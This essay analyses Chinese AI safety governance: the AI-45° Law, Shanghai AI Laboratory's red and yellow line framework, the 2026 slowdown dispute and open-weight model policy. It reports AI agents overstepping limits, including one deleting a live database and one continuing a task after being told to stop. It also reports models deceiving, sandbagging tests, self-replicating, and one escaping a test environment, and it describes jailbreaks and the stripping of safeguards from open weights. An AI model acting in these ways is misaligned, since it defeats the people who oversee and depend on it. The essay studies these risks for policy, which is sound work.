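Yang and colleagues try to define "together" more precisely by imagining a graph with AI capability on one axis and safety on the other. They argue that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, should follow the 45-degree diagonal. The paper presents this AI-45° Law as a guiding principle; it is neither a legal rule nor an observed pattern.

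The paper argues that safety lags behind capability, which puts today's AI below the diagonal, but it allows some flexibility in the short run. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director and a co-author, had explained the idea at the World AI Conference in July 2024. He accepted short-term fluctuations but said that AI should not stay below the line for long. He also opposed staying above it for long, because too much caution would hold back development and industry.

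A 45-degree line means something only if the axes have units. The paper gives none, so which side of the line a model falls on depends on the choice of scale. Suppose a developer reduces the share of dangerous requests that its model answers from 10 percent to 1 percent, while the length of the tasks the model can complete doubles. If safety is the share of dangerous requests the model refuses, it has risen from 90 to 99 percent, a gain of a tenth, which is far less than the gain in capability. If safety is how rarely the safeguards fail, it has improved tenfold, which is more than the gain in capability.

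The paper instead divides safety work into the three layers of a "Causal Ladder": roughly aligning a model's behaviour with human values, being able to intervene in what it does, and building systems that can reflect on their own conduct. These layers can be used to rank systems, but not to show that one step of safety matches one step of capability.

It also matters whether following the diagonal means being on it or moving parallel to it. If capability (*C*) and safety (*S*) could be measured on a common scale, the diagonal would be *S* = *C*. A system that starts 20 points below it, at *S* = *C* − 20, and gains equally on both axes will stay 20 points below it. Safety has to grow faster than capability for the system to reach the diagonal. The paper places current AI below the diagonal, so its law calls for faster progress on safety, slower progress on capability, or both.

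A sudden jump in capability makes this problem worse. If a new training method doubles a model's capability while its safeguards stay the same, the model moves away from the line. It can return only if safety improves while capability is held constant, which amounts to a pause. The developer could instead call the jump short-run flexibility, but without units or a time limit, developers could say that about any jump.

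Shanghai AI Lab's later *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) cites the AI-45° Law as its guide but gives developers more definite instructions, sorting models into zones by the danger they pose. A model in the green zone can go into routine use with monitoring. One in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model crosses a red line into the red zone, the report requires "suspension of development and/or deployment" until the developer has reduced the risk. The "and/or" leaves open whether a developer could keep training a model it is not allowed to release.

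The laboratory tested 18 models and put none in the red zone, though it could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It also found that newer models had gradually lower safety scores on cyberattacks, manipulation and collusion between AI agents. If capability is rising and safety is falling, AI is moving away from the diagonal, and the 45° principle calls for a correction. The zones are meant to apply that principle, but they didn't require anyone to stop, because no model had crossed a red line. The laboratory asked only for more attention from researchers.

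### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to an AP report in The Korea Times, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). He wrote that a global slowdown "will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger", and he urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In effect, he was asking China to slow down while it was behind and to accept measures intended to keep it behind.

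Global Times, a state-run newspaper, replied the next day with an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The editorial, quoted at more length in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from global AI governance. It also said removing China from AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control". This is a safety argument for Chinese development, but the quoted passages do not explain how another competitor at the frontier would reduce the risk.

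Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered for the government on 14 September, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. A day later he was less dismissive of the danger. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that he called for countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and repeated that China puts equal emphasis on AI development and security. He also pointed to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released on 14 September. According to Mint, the framework calls for monitoring whether AI's progress could exceed people's expectations and their ability to control it.

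Guo's quoted remarks do not directly address how fast companies should train new models, so the headline of Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, goes slightly beyond the ministry's words. It still probably describes the policy correctly. SCSP reports that before meeting Xi in Washington later that month, Donald Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not agree to slow development.

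Analysts outside the Chinese government offer several explanations for China's resistance to a pause. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The News International (*Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because it considers AI a "core sovereignty capability". Chan emphasises timing. In his account, American companies fear that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, may soon escape human control. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, and they think the critical moment is a long way off. He asks why they would slow down for a crisis they don't expect soon.

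SCSP argues that the Chinese debate is mainly between control and speed, whereas the American one is between safety and speed. Chen Yixin's essay, published on the same day as Amodei's, fits this account well. He listed six categories of AI risk, starting with political security, which included fabricated videos of senior leaders that might cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter governance of data and online information, better risk monitoring and domestic technology, but not a slowdown in AI development.

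Many people in China also seem confident that the state could deal with a rogue AI. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which draws on a New York Times report, describes the imagined response as pulling the plug, shutting down the internet and detaining those responsible. If that would work, there is little reason to slow down in advance. Amodei's proposal assumes instead that by the time anyone recognises the danger, it may be too late to contain it. The two sides would disagree about this even if they trusted each other completely.

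These explanations overlap, and the evidence does not show which one matters most to China's leaders. The proposal to keep China behind would have been enough to make the foreign ministry hostile, but a fairer offer might also have met with little enthusiasm. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term.

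### What Chinese experts made of it

Just before the dispute, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, had published an article in *Foreign Policy* that described AI safety as an area where the two countries were beginning to agree. She cited the heads of two Chinese AI companies, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai, who had publicly discussed AGI and stressed long-term development, safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Testing models and releasing them carefully is compatible with building them as fast as before.

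Chinese experts gave a fuller response at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, which Tsinghua co-hosted. By then Amodei had published another essay, proposing a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told the forum that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him opposing "restrictions that hinder AI development simply because of one concern or another". Gao has also considered the dangers of AI, and the Carnegie Endowment describes an early paper and lectures by him as a sign that influential Chinese scientists were thinking about catastrophic risks.

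Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which is based on reporting by the South China Morning Post. An AI that builds its own successor might well do one or both. Gao and Amodei may agree on more than the headlines suggest, although Gao would restrict particular systems while Amodei wants to slow all frontier AI development.

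Gong Ke was more suspicious of the people calling for a slowdown. He said evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. He also wanted companies to be required to report AI incidents. His suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would benefit from keeping Chinese competitors behind. But AI companies that want to move faster also have vested interests, and market forces reflect those.

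The panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Their opposition is therefore harder to explain by a belief that the danger is remote, which Chan attributed to Chinese companies in September.

### When a developer would have to stop

The equal-weight formula doesn't require anyone to stop developing AI, but some of the people and institutions that use it support halts or restrictions in certain cases. Shanghai AI Laboratory would suspend work on a model in the red zone, the *Science* article that Xue and Yao signed would let governments halt dangerous projects, and Gao would restrict systems that could rewrite their goals. These proposals all depend on what a particular system can do, whereas the 2023 letter that Zeng signed sought to slow the whole field while safety research caught up.

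Stopping at a specified danger, as Gao proposes, has a clear advantage over a general slowdown because it leaves harmless and useful work alone, but it only works if someone notices the danger in time. Xue, who moderated the Hong Kong session, warned that even a leading developer might be unable to predict when its model will exceed its limits, according to The Free Press Journal. If a system rewrites its goals before the developer learns that it can, the restriction comes too late. The developer would therefore need to stop earlier, with a margin for error. The less reliable its tests are, the larger that margin must be, and the more Gao's proposal resembles the slowdown that Gao opposes.

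Chinese law requires developers to register public-facing models and get approval before release, so the state can keep a model off the market. But NDTV reports that the law doesn't require developers to test whether a model could help make chemical or biological weapons, and the 2023 rules exempt models that a company trains but doesn't release. SCSP says that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking rules on politically sensitive content than about reaching some future capability threshold. In practice, then, the authorities are more likely to block a model for what it says about a subject like Taiwan than for its ability to help make weapons.

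That leaves most of the decision to the companies. According to Concordia AI figures reported by NDTV, only five of China's ten leading AI firms published safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results. If a model crossed a red line in one of those tests, outsiders would have no obvious way of knowing that the company ought to stop.

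## Which dangers the institutions name, and where they draw red lines

Chinese AI safety institutions have described many dangers, but they rank them differently and mean different things by a "red line". Some red lines rule out an outcome, such as mass deaths, while others rule out a model behavior, such as copying itself without permission.

### Two lists of dangers

At CnAISDA's closed-door workshop in July 2026, Andrew Yao named three major categories of risk from frontier AI: misuse, long-horizon loss of control and cognitive erosion. This list comes from a paraphrase of his remarks by the Institute for AI International Governance. "Long-horizon" usually describes tasks that take an AI agent many steps over hours or days, so Yao probably meant an agent that escapes human control during such a task. He could also have meant a danger in the distant future, which would be much harder to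 test for. Cognitive erosion presumably means that people lose the ability to think for themselves as they leave more of their thinking to AI.

The list's three categories cover an attack on a power grid, which would count as misuse, but an ordinary AI malfunction in a hospital doesn't fit easily into any of them. This gap is surprising because the workshop was about critical infrastructure.

Four months later a much larger group produced a longer list. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, led the work on the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based international organisation that grew out of an annual Chinese event. Contributors included Xue Lan, Gong Ke, CAICT staff and employees of Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, as well as several foreign experts. A disclaimer states that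 the report does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country, so it would be wrong to quote it as Huawei's view or the government's. It leaves out military AI and sorts the remaining risks into five groups:

1. Misuse and criminal risks, such as fraud and cyberattacks. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded scams that use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials.
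2. Information integrity risks, meaning false or misleading content. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn.
3. Critical system risks, where AI fails in infrastructure or public services, or people rely on it too heavily. Many banks, for example, could depend on the same few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models.
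4. Social cognition and structural risks, which build up slowly in jobs, education and people's judgment.
5. Catastrophic and existential risks, including loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

The order broadly follows the evidence of harm so far. The writing group considers the first three the most pressing because they have already hurt people. It describes the effects of the fourth as gradual and the triggers of the fifth as poorly understood.

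Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. An OECD monitor recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, 4,600 in 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. But the monitor counts media reports, so part of the rise may reflect journalists' growing interest in AI, and the writing group warns against treating it as a rise in actual incidents. The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs lost in industries highly exposed to AI. It could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring.

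The best support for Yao's worry about cognitive erosion is an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers did better during practice, but when they lost access to it, they scored about 17 percent lower in exams than students who had never used AI. This is good evidence that a badly designed tutor can hinder learning, though not that people's ability to think is declining in general.

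The writing group lists catastrophic risks last but does not treat them as the lowest priority. It bases its response on how urgent a situation is and how bad the consequences could be. For example, a voice scam needs a fast reaction, while changes in the job market need long-term monitoring. Where harm could be both sudden and hard to reverse, the group wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment and remain able to take over, roll back or shut down the system.

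The group is most cautious about artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or substantially exceeds the best human performance across important fields. It argues that people have no rigorous scientific guarantee that they could control such a system, so research towards it should proceed cautiously until there is adequate assurance of safety. By applying this caution to research as well as release, the group goes further than most Chinese statements. But its report sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences, so developers cannot tell from it when they should stop rather than proceed cautiously.

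Zeng has warned about human extinction for years, but the report he led puts it last. The report orders dangers by documented harm, so a catastrophe that hasn't happened falls near the bottom, no matter how much the writers worry about it.

### Red lines for what a model may do

CnAISDA's Paris initiative called for agreement on red lines and "early warning thresholds", but did not propose any. Two months earlier, Yang and colleagues had used much the same language in their paper on the AI-45° Law. They proposed a "Yellow Line" of early-warning thresholds to show when a system was approaching a red line, and said that scientists needed to agree on where to put it. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, because their employer, Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a founder of CnAISDA.

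In their scheme, a model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, while one above it needs more rigorous checks and stronger safety measures. They meant the scheme to complement the policies under which Anthropic and other companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao helped start, have been more specific about what to forbid. The World Internet Conference report cites the statement from the group's Beijing meeting, together with other calls for red lines, on five kinds of capability that need safeguards in advance:

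- self-replication without authorisation
- deception
- power-seeking
- cyberattacks
- help with making weapons

The Chinese and Western scientists who sign IDAIS statements do so as individuals, and the statements don't bind any government. But the list of red lines gives testers behavior to look for. It is much easier to check whether an agent copies itself to another machine than whether it threatens humanity.

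Acceptable uses of AI can involve behaviour similar to what the red lines prohibit. A model that bluffs in a card game is deceiving its opponent, and a security company may want a model to attack the company's own network. An agent that asks for more computing power to finish a job is seeking a modest kind of power. Each red line therefore needs a further condition, usually about who gave permission and how much harm could follow. People who agree on the five headings may well disagree about those conditions.

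At its London meeting in April 2026, the group warned that models are getting better at tasks such as pathogen design, and that this reduces the expertise someone would need to misuse biology.

### How the Shanghai framework works

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have turned the idea of red and yellow lines into a procedure for developers, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. They published version 2.0 in July 2026, a year after the first version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document for models that anyone can download, describes six stages in version 2.0: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance.

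A red line in this framework is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early-warning indicator that calls for stronger safety measures. Version 2.0 specifies red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. Because nobody can observe an outcome until it has happened, developers have to judge whether a model could bring it about. The framework breaks this judgment into three parts:

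- *Deployment environment* is where the model runs and under what constraints, including who uses it, which laws apply and who oversees it.
- *Threat source* is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It may be a criminal, but it may also be a careless operator or a flaw in the model's own goals.
- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. The most important are "bottleneck" capabilities, the ones whose presence or absence does most to determine whether the harm can happen.

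Looking at all three is sensible because the same model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. A model that finds software flaws is useful to a security company that supervises its staff and records what they do. If anonymous users can reach the model, some will use it to look for flaws in other people's systems.

Tse and colleagues add societal resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand and recover from the harm. In their account, a model crosses a threshold when the other three factors together exceed what society can absorb. A red line can therefore move even if the model doesn't change. For example, a model that helps with genetic engineering might be tolerable in a country that requires DNA suppliers to screen their orders, but not in one that doesn't. A developer that serves both countries from the same website would have to choose which one to design for. That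 choice is harder because Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgment instead of a separate test for each factor, so two careful assessors could reach different answers.

### From a biological danger to a release decision

Suppose that a developer wants to offer a new model through its own online service, and that the model is good at biology.

The developer first identifies how the model could contribute to harm. For instance, someone with a little laboratory training might be trying to grow a dangerous pathogen but keep failing because of mistakes in the procedure. If the model can explain those mistakes, it removes an obstacle that might have stopped the attack. Under the framework, this would count as misuse rather than an accident, a loss of control or a systemic risk.

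In the second stage, the developer sets thresholds. The red line might be the deliberate release of a pathogen that kills many people. A reasonable yellow line would be a model's ability to correct failed experiments that a novice could not correct alone.

The next step is analysis, which developers should do before building the model, before deploying it and while people are using it. For its July 2025 report, Shanghai AI Lab tested whether models could find errors in biological laboratory procedures, how much they knew about hazardous biology, and whether they refused improper requests for that knowledge. Testing refusals isn't enough on its own, because a user may find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that gets around the model's safeguards. Developers must also consider whether users can sign up anonymously, and which of them would have the equipment to act on the model's advice.

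The fourth stage, evaluation, puts the model in one of the three zones. If it doesn't help with failed experiments, it is in the green zone and the developer can release it with routine monitoring. If it helps a good deal but the developer can control who uses it and how, it is in the yellow zone. If its safeguards are so weak that the unacceptable outcome could realistically happen, it is in the red zone and the developer should suspend it.

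For a yellow-zone model, mitigation includes checking users' identities, restricting what they can ask and what the model can answer, and overseeing where customers deploy it. The developer then evaluates the model again and repeats the process until the remaining risk is acceptable.

Governance, the last stage, covers the developer's risk committees, review boards and lines of responsibility. In this example, the committees and boards might approve full access for verified biologists and more restricted access for everyone else. If testers kept getting around the restrictions, the committees should postpone the release.

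The procedure is weakest in the step from analysis to evaluation. The tests measure what a model knows and whether it can troubleshoot an experiment, but the red line concerns deaths. To connect test results to the red line, someone has to estimate how much the model would improve an attacker's chances. Shanghai AI Laboratory did not have a good estimate in 2025, and said that a firmer answer on biological and chemical risks would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment.

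### What the laboratory's tests found

The July 2025 report is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how the zones work in practice. Anyone could download 13 of the 18 models it covered, including versions of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The other five came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| Area | What the laboratory tested | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into a server to find a hidden piece of text; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
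| Biology and chemistry | Correcting biological experiments; hazardous knowledge and refusals | Yellow zone possible for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
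| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow a developer's goal while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy of itself on other machines without supervision | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Cooperating with other AI agents to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

On deception and self-replication, the models that left the green zone were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. This fits the worry that some dangers grow with capability. The laboratory assigned no zone for collusion because that risk comes from several agents working together, which a comparison of one model's capability and risk cannot capture.

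Models in the yellow zone for persuasion are supposed to be released only under controls, but most of the models the laboratory tested were already available for download, so their developers could no longer control who used them.

In February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab updated the evaluation to version 1.5, which focused on five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The lab added more complex cyberattack scenarios and tested how well newly released models could persuade other models. The update left out biology and chemistry, so it did not settle the most worrying open question from 2025. It also left out collusion, although AI45Lab, the project's website, still lists fraud by groups of agents as a risk area.

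The laboratory's 2025 finding on cyberattacks is too old to offer reassurance about the models of late 2026. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The World Internet Conference report notes that frontier models have carried out multi-step attacks on undefended test networks, though they cannot yet on their own complete an entire attack on a well-defended target.

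### ForesightSafety Bench

Beijing-AISI published a much broader set of tests, *ForesightSafety Bench*, in February 2026 (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *ForesightSafety Bench* divides AI safety into 94 kinds of risk under 20 headings. Seven headings cover basic safety, such as privacy, harmful content and agents that ignore instructions. Five cover newer or larger dangers, from robots and scientific research to human extinction, and eight cover particular sectors such as healthcare and finance. The researchers tested 22 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen, and used five jailbreak methods to attack their safeguards.

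Nearly all the models did well on harmful content and sector-specific risks, but much worse on agents, science, robots, social manipulation and catastrophic risks. Some agents carried on with a task after a person had told them to stop, which the researchers call "goal fixation". Models also deceived their opponents in strategic games without being told to. The researchers think developers have trained their models mainly against the oldest and best-known risks, and that the models have learned to avoid forbidden words more than to recognise harmful intentions. This is plausible, but the test scores don't establish what caused the gap in performance.

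The jailbreak tests changed the rankings considerably. Llama models appeared robust when researchers asked them harmful questions directly, but jailbreaks raised their failure rates several-fold, and in some cases by orders of magnitude. Claude models remained robust, and in some tests failed less often under attack than without it. A safety test that includes only direct questions could therefore put a model in the wrong zone.

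The results are also relevant to the claim that safety and development are compatible. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long chains of reasoning, was less safe on several measures than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2. Tong and colleagues conclude that pursuing extreme reasoning ability often inevitably reduces safety. But they also found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview resisted attacks on basic safety much better than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. A newer model can evidently be safer if its developer works on safety, so "inevitably" is too strong a conclusion from the DeepSeek comparison.

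Overall, Claude models ranked as the safest, with DeepSeek and GPT models alongside or close behind. The ranking only compares models with one another, so the top model could still be capable of helping someone build a weapon. The benchmark is useful for finding neglected risks, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs a fixed limit of the kind the Shanghai framework tries to provide.

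### Loss of control in the government's frameworks

The Chinese government has described loss of control in increasing detail in three editions of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The first, published in September 2024 under the guidance of the CAC, said nobody could rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, this was the first time China had explicitly included such a scenario in an AI safety framework.

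*AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), published in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, reported that the government wrote the September 2025 second edition with research organisations and leading companies. The edition warned of a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence, after which it might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website later said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The commentary is evidence of how people close to the regulator read the text, but it does not have the same standing as the text.

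In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the second edition about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, considers the finer classification of risks and the principle of grading them among the most important changes. Grading is the closest the government has come to the laboratory's zones, since both assume that different levels of risk need different responses.

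The third edition, from September 2026, focuses more on AI agents. According to the World Internet Conference report, this edition has a separate section on managing agents' risks and sorts AI risks in general into three kinds: those from the technology itself, those from its use and those that follow indirectly. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the change in an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), arguing that what agents do in virtual space now directly affects the physical world.

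Some of these concerns had already appeared in more practical guidance. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other departments told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July 2025, an agent on a coding platform had deleted a business's live database after the user asked it to pause code changes. Such failures are a more ordinary problem than an AI that competes with humanity for power, but engineers can start working on them now.

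At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks. "Intrinsic" and "derivative" are categories from the government's frameworks, which suggests that the top leadership had adopted language from technical documents. A public remark by Xi also makes it safer for Chinese officials and companies to spend time on loss of control. But nearly everyone shares the aim of keeping AI under human control, and Xi did not say what AI behavior would require a shutdown.

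### Who decides when a model has crossed a line

Under the Shanghai framework, the developer's own committees consider the test results, apply the thresholds and decide which zone the model belongs in. This makes sense because the developer usually has the best access to the model before release and knows how it was trained. But the developer also loses money if it delays a release, and it may lose customers to a competitor that sets its yellow line higher. Shanghai AI Laboratory can test other companies' public models and publish the results, but its framework gives it no power to make those companies stop.

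Whether self-replication crosses a red line can depend on who decides. If a model installs a working copy of itself on another machine during a test, the laboratory may treat this as an early warning and put the model in the yellow zone. Someone who applies the IDAIS list strictly might say the model has reached a red line. The developer could reply that the testers had given permission, so the replication was not *unauthorised*. All three positions are reasonable, and the institutions have not said which should prevail.

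The same problem arose in practice when Kimi K3 escaped from its British test environment. The escape could be a warning of loss of control, or it could mostly show that the environment was badly secured. The British institute can report what happened, but it does not decide whether a company may release a model. That decision is up to Moonshot, which has an interest in blaming poor security.

The Chinese authorities could settle such disputes, and the CAC already controls the public launch of AI services. But the government's framework is voluntary. Wen expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when supervising companies, which may give it some force. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. A law could make some of the framework's recommendations compulsory, though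 research on legislation is an early step.

Outside assessors could also help. Chinese standards allow developers to hire third parties to assess their models, and expect outside evaluators and security researchers to examine open ones. Reuters notes that Anthropic has proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not. This matters because a developer that hires its own assessor can usually choose what the assessor sees, and may look for a more agreeable one next time. A monitor inside the company would be harder to avoid, but would need the right to see internal models and someone outside the company to report to.

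Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group wants countries to coordinate their safety evaluations and make it possible to check whether companies keep their promises. The group would divide responsibility according to each party's control over a model, information and ability to respond. This is a fair way to assign blame after an accident, but it works less well for deciding whether to release a model, because the party with the most control and information at that point is usually the developer whose judgment needs checking.

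## Open-weight models as a test of the position

A developer that offers its model as an online service can correct a bad release decision by tightening the safeguards, blocking a customer or switching the model off. It gives up these options if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and modify it, and nobody can recall the copies.

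Open-weight models are useful because anyone can run and modify them, but this also makes them hard to police. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and a programmer can adapt one to a language that large developers neglect. Chinese companies publish some of the most capable open-weight models, so the claim that safety and development must advance together has practical consequences here. Full release spreads the benefits furthest, but it is the only step that a developer cannot undo.

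### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

On 10 February 2025, the day before CnAISDA's launch, Fu Ying argued about open-source AI with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that Fu said open source offers "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that the technology giants' secrecy makes people nervous. Bengio objected that open source also lets criminals misuse the technology, but conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT.

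Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), her own institute's account, says Fu was describing how Chinese academics and companies see the matter, so her remarks should not be quoted as government policy. She was not dismissing the gravest risks either. FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists her as a signatory of three of the group's statements.

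The best argument for Fu's view is that outsiders can check an open model for themselves. With a closed model, they see only what the company allows. With the weights, they can repeat the developer's safety tests, look for behaviour it did not report and study the model's internal workings, which some safety research requires. This matters especially to researchers in China, who have little chance of getting such access to an American company's best model.

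Bengio's best argument is that the safeguards are released as part of the weights, so anyone able to change the weights can remove them. One competent group is enough, because it can pass the altered model to people who could not have made it themselves. If the model can help with a catastrophic attack, having many honest users does not offset the harm a few dangerous ones could do.

Fu's argument is stronger on detecting problems than on solving them. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary open-source software, most users want the fix and install it. But if a model helps people write malicious code, the people using it for that have no reason to install a safer version. Bengio could therefore admit that DeepSeek was easier to inspect without weakening his warning about criminals.

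### The framework of Concordia AI and Z.ai

In 2026 Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai published the most detailed Chinese attempt to address this disagreement, as a companion to the general framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory. The companion document covers only open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of frontier models, which excludes most open models.

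Tse and colleagues begin with four groups of benefits. Openness lets outsiders examine models, helps researchers, spreads adoption and innovation (including defensive security work), and distributes power beyond a few companies and countries, including to developing regions.

Then they list the ways in which openness increases the risk of misuse:

- The developer can no longer see who uses the model or for what.
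- Malicious groups with money and expertise can build on a capable model without supervision.
- Users can strip out safety features and share the result.
- Nobody can force users to keep the labels that mark text or images as AI-made.

Their first accident risk is that further training, even on harmless data, can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. The second is that if many products depend on the same few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to all the products built on it, while repairs reach only the users who install them.

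Tse and colleagues expect the risk from malicious groups to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining the largest models takes so much computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), for example, gives a minimum hardware requirement of 217 GB for one of Z.ai's recent models. But the framework also points out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users. The computing power needed for retraining therefore limits how many people can make a dangerous version, but not how many can use it.

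### Why the limits are stricter than for closed models

The framework takes its red and yellow lines from the general framework. It also uses the same four dimensions to assess risk, all of which change when a model's weights are released: deployment environment, threat source, enabling capability and societal resilience.

When a model's weights are released openly, the deployment environment is anywhere with enough computing power. The threat sources range from ordinary users with a published jailbreak to organisations with the resources of an AI developer, and there is no way to give access to some and not others. The relevant capability is the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the model through further training, rather than what the model can do at release.

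Z.ai's models show why this last change is necessary. The *GLM-5.3* model card says that the model uses the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that all its gains came from later training. On ExploitBench, a test of turning real software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so in principle a wealthy attacker could have attempted similar training. A test of GLM-5.2 as released would have missed this potential for improvement.

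Societal resilience can rise or fall. Defenders also get the weights and can use them to find and repair weaknesses. Whether society becomes safer depends on whether defenders adapt faster than models improve and reach attackers.

Because of these changes, Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to react to warning signs earlier. A closed model's access controls reduce the risk, so its developer can tolerate a higher level of capability. If the weights are public, the same capability is more likely to lead to unchecked misuse. The framework allows the limits to rise later if community safety work proves effective, but it doesn't quantify the limits or the extra margin.

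### What developers should do before and after release

Most of the safety work on an open-weight model has to happen before release. Tse and colleagues think the most durable protection is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, because users cannot reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. However, a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool.

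Safeguards added after training are much weaker. Some methods make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed them by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Under the framework, developers should therefore attack their own model by retraining or editing it to bring out its worst behaviour, and give auditors full access to the weights. Developers should also estimate the model's marginal risk, meaning how much more harm people could do with it than with existing tools.

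The results put the model in one of the general framework's three zones. Only a model in the green zone may go straight to full release. In that zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that someone has deliberately made dangerous. In the yellow zone, the developer has to restrict or stage the release, for example by starting with approved researchers or a hosted service. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

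Many of the downloadable models that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested in 2025 would not have qualified for immediate full release under this standard, because they were in the yellow zone for persuasion.

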